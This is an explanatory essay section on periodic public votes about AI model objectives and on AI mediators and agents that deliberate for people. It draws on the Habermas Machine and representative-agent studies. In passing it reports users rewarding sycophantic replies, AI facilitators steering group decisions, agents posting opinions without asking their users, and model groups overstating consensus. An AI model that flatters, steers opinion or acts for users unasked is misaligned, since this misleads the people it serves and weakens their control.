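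People's choices can also conflict with wishes they still hold. Honesty was a recurring theme in the PRISM texts, but when the same participants rated conversations in 2025, they tended to rate flattering ones higher. After controlling for reply length, each extra point on a ten-point scale of sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) was associated with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100. A repeat vote should therefore include concrete cases and forced choices as well as the objectives, all worded the same way each time.

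### When should a company ask again?

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that agreement reached today will go out of date as capabilities, attitudes and laws change. It proposes asking affected people periodically, for example by voting, but doesn't say how often. The 2023 policies for AI assistants called for regular policy updates but didn't set a date for them either.

The simplest arrangement is an expiry date. Each objective could lapse after, for example, two years unless the public renewed it. But if the company's own policy then took over, a company that disliked an objective could remove it by postponing the vote. It would be safer to keep the old objective in force until the new vote takes place, and to state publicly that the vote is overdue.

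Asking the same people to vote again measures change more precisely than asking new people. On a question that splits opinion evenly, two votes by separate samples of 300 can easily differ by 8 points through chance. If the same 300 people vote twice and a fifth of them switch sides, that figure falls to about 5 points. But at PRISM's rate of return, organisers would have to start with about 850 people to have 300 left after 22 months, and those who stayed might not be typical. A new sample avoids this problem and includes people who have only recently begun to use chatbots. Making half the voters returning participants and half new ones would help organisers tell whether people have changed their minds or the mix of people has changed.

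A vote on the old text can't show what is missing from it, so a company should sometimes run a whole new dialogue as well. Some differences between the old and new dialogues would be due to chance rather than change. If one person in 300 would raise a certain concern, there is a 63% chance that someone raises it in a dialogue of 300 people, and a 46% chance that it comes up in only one of two such dialogues. Running two dialogues at the same time would show how much the results vary by chance.

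Fixed review dates will sometimes come at the wrong time. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then hardly moved for three years. A company could also name events that require an early review, such as a model gaining the ability to contact other people, a relevant change in the law, or a sharp fall in support within one segment.

The last of these would set off false alarms. If organisers track 20 segments of 100 people each, and true support stays at 90% in all of them, there is still roughly a one in six chance that support in at least one segment will appear to fall by more than 10 points. When that happens, organisers should run a larger survey of that segment before anybody rewrites an objective.

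Reviews also give a company more chances to get the answer it wants. It could call a new vote whenever an objective became inconvenient, and stop holding votes once the public rejected that objective. To prevent this, the company would have to fix the wording, the dates and the conditions for calling a vote in advance. It could also require two votes in a row against an objective before removing it.

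## Can AI agents take part on people's behalf?

Few people have time to join every discussion about how a model should behave, even if each takes only an hour. Some questions are also hard to put to the public because they require technical training or depend on information that a company keeps secret. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) suggests sending AI agents to such discussions in people's place.

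Software already predicts participants' missing votes, and GPT-4 drafted the mental-health objectives. A language model can also mediate by proposing compromises to a group and revising them, or speak for someone who is absent. Both roles leave less of the process in people's own words than drafting does.

An AI that only drafts summaries can still leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 Americans' answers to ten policy questions, and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority views. Having another model check the summaries wouldn't have helped much, because the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. A small model that the researchers trained on human ratings reached only about 0.48, so a vote by the participants remains the better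 check.

### How the Habermas Machine mediates

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine combines drafting with a simulated vote. Its forerunner came from Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, who trained a language model to write statements that small British groups would accept. The model wrote 16 candidates, a reward model predicted how far each member would agree with each one, and software picked the candidate with the highest value of

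$$W_\alpha=\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Here *u*ᵢ is person *i*'s predicted agreement, and a higher α gives more weight to the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. As α approaches 1, it ranks statements by the product of everyone's agreement, much as group-aware consensus does with groups. As α grows without limit, it ranks them by the agreement of the least satisfied member (max-min). In practice, the choice of α did not reliably change how much people agreed with the winning statement, perhaps because 16 drafts from one model were too similar.

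The statements reflected the opinions of the particular group. When the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling them, those members rated their agreement with the resulting statement about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, but they did not rate its quality lower.

The Habermas Machine replaced the formula with ranked voting and added a round of criticism:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
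2. A language model drafts many group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. Software combines the predicted rankings, for example by the Schulze method. This picks the statement that would beat every other one in a head-to-head vote, if there is one, and has a rule for resolving cycles like Condorcet's.
4. The participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
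5. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the participants rank those too.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in the UK. In 75 of the groups, one member competed with the machine as a mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. The machine's bigger practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

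Participants chose statements revised after criticism over the originals about two thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, they also preferred revisions that used their criticisms to revisions that ignored them, so they weren't just favouring the latest version.

Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of people on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. Participants in a collective dialogue do much the same, so a dialogue may reveal existing agreement without increasing it. However, the convergence may not require AI, because groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement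 won.

The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those revised after criticism. Participants' own views still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

### Objections to AI mediation

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the participants never argue with each other. Each person writes alone, and the machine compares and combines the responses. He also thinks the design makes agreement a necessary outcome, whereas the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, after whom the developers named the machine, asks only that people be open to agreement. He also objects that a language model wrote the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive comments, though he accepts that organisers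 could use the machine with participants' own questions.

In a later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply in effect that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. But they warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". For 1,000 people, they suggest finding common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among clusters of tables, so that participants can inspect each stage. They also point out that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, and that participants could misstate their opinions to shift the compromise in their favor.

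A mediator can also influence a decision without increasing agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase consensus, though participants preferred having one. It did change where the money went, mainly because its summaries kept repeating unusual proposals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models how such a bias can grow as people keep exchanging views through the same AI. The 2024 study found no link between the slant of the machine's statements and the direction in which opinions moved, but its discussions were short.

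*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation with an AI facilitator, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The mental-health sample already had too few people who worry about AI, and using an AI mediator could make that shortage worse.

### Sending an agent instead

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) evaluates a representative by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have if the person had taken part. This test is sensible for a group of five, but in a group of 1,000 one participant rarely changes the outcome, so even a bad representative would usually pass. If all 1,000 participants had representatives that erred in the same direction, the combined errors could reverse the outcome.

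Agents on Habermolt, a public website where they deliberate for their users, show signs of such a shared tendency. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *Habermolt* how an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join discussions without asking. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote this way began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". On a similarity measure where 1 is the closest possible match, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.75 when agents worked from their notes and 0.65 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive.

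Users can correct what their agents write, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. An organiser shouldn't assume the other 83 approved, since many may never have looked at what their agents wrote.

### Which agents get their way

Anthis and colleagues measured influence with a budget. Each of five agents interviews a simulated person, and the agents then discuss how to divide money among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities are consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. Another model drafts a budget after each round. If *p*ₖ is the percentage that a person wants for priority *k*, and *g*ₖ is the percentage in the group's final budget, their similarity is

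$$S=100-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-g_k|$$

Someone who wants 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and gets 25% for each, has a similarity of 80.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, agents got budgets closer to what their person wanted when that person told them to write more, cooperate less or state exact figures. Agents also did better when they spoke later in the round or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. Whether they argued analytically or through personal stories made no significant difference.

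In a repeat of the experiment with Google models, the final budget's similarity to what each simulated person wanted averaged 75 when that person had an agent and 69 when they did not, a difference of about 6 points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3.4 points, and choosing the lowest level of cooperation instead of the highest added about 3.1. If the last two effects add together, choosing the better instructions for an agent matters about as much as having one.

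This is unfair even if nobody intends to cheat, because people who understand agents or can afford a better model get more of what they want. Organisers could set a fixed message length, rotate the speaking order and run every agent on the same model. But whoever supplies that model could bias every agent at once, so a company that consults the public about its own chatbot shouldn't also supply the agents.

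### What participants thought of their agents

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, meaning that they had published their hypotheses in advance. In it, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order:

| Process | What the participant did | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | joined a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | answered an interview, then an agent spoke for them | 6.9 |
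| Single AI | answered an interview, then one AI wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues calculate that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness could be due to chance. The 68% figure comes from a questionnaire after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% for the side-by-side ratings at the end of the study, and about 40% for ratings that participants gave during the processes.

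No participant discussed anything with another human, so the study can't show how agents compare with a collective dialogue or a citizens' assembly. When asked to choose between agents and a discussion with other people, participants split evenly. The study also didn't cover technical or confidential topics, where agents would supposedly be most useful. Confidential topics look especially difficult, because people can't check what their agent did in a discussion they can't read.

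Participants with less cooperative agents were more eager to have an agent represent them. People may therefore choose instructions that give them more influence and others less. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

People may also be less likely to reconsider when they don't join the discussion themselves. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, and some of the change in both cases is probably because people answer inconsistently, since few would divide a budget identically twice.

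### Why did the simulated people agree until they had a budget?

Anthis and colleagues had their agents divide budgets because the agents agreed too easily on text. Disagreement persisted only when they had a budget to divide. In a separate set of 1,000 simulations, agents wrote three to ten rules for "AI swarms", groups of AI agents that work together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents had already agreed. The simulated people gave their group's rules an average of 4.65 out of 5 for representing their perspective. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's rules 90% of the time, and in the rules of a group they had played no part in 69% of the time.

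A likely reason is that five people can each add a favourite rule to a list without anyone giving up theirs, but spending more of a budget on one priority leaves less for others.

The mental-health objectives are more like the list, because voters never had to give up one objective for another. Gita and Hugo, the invented voters who disagreed about alerting a relative, both supported the user's safety and control. If they divided 100 points between these two objectives in proportion to their weights, Gita would split them 77 to 23 and Hugo 43 to 57, so their budgets would have a similarity of only 66.

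The simulations are weak evidence that real voters would agree on a text and then split over a budget. The rules and the budgets covered different subjects, so trade-offs weren't the only difference between them. Language models also agree more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models started from the beliefs of real participants in a logic puzzle and converged more than the real groups had. When they agreed almost completely, they were mostly wrong. Models in reasoning mode reached nearly as much consensus when they couldn't see each other's messages, which suggests that their agreement came from shared tendencies rather than persuasion. Simulated users were also a poor match for real ones in PRISM-X.

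Real people do not always disagree about how to split a budget. In the charity experiment, the median consensus score was already 91 after the first conversation, although dividing money among good causes is probably easier than deciding how much privacy to give up for safety.

Low and colleagues examined more directly whether specific statements lose support. On Habermolt, the statements that won the agents' vote scored about 2 out of 5 for being concrete enough to act on, while statements from a model told to be specific scored between 3 and 4. The researchers then had two other models judge whether each specific statement represented the agents' users better than a plain summary did. The specific statement won in 26% of one model's clear verdicts and 87% of the other's, so the users themselves would have to say which they accept. For the mental-health objectives, organisers could ask voters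 to divide 100 points among those they had just approved.
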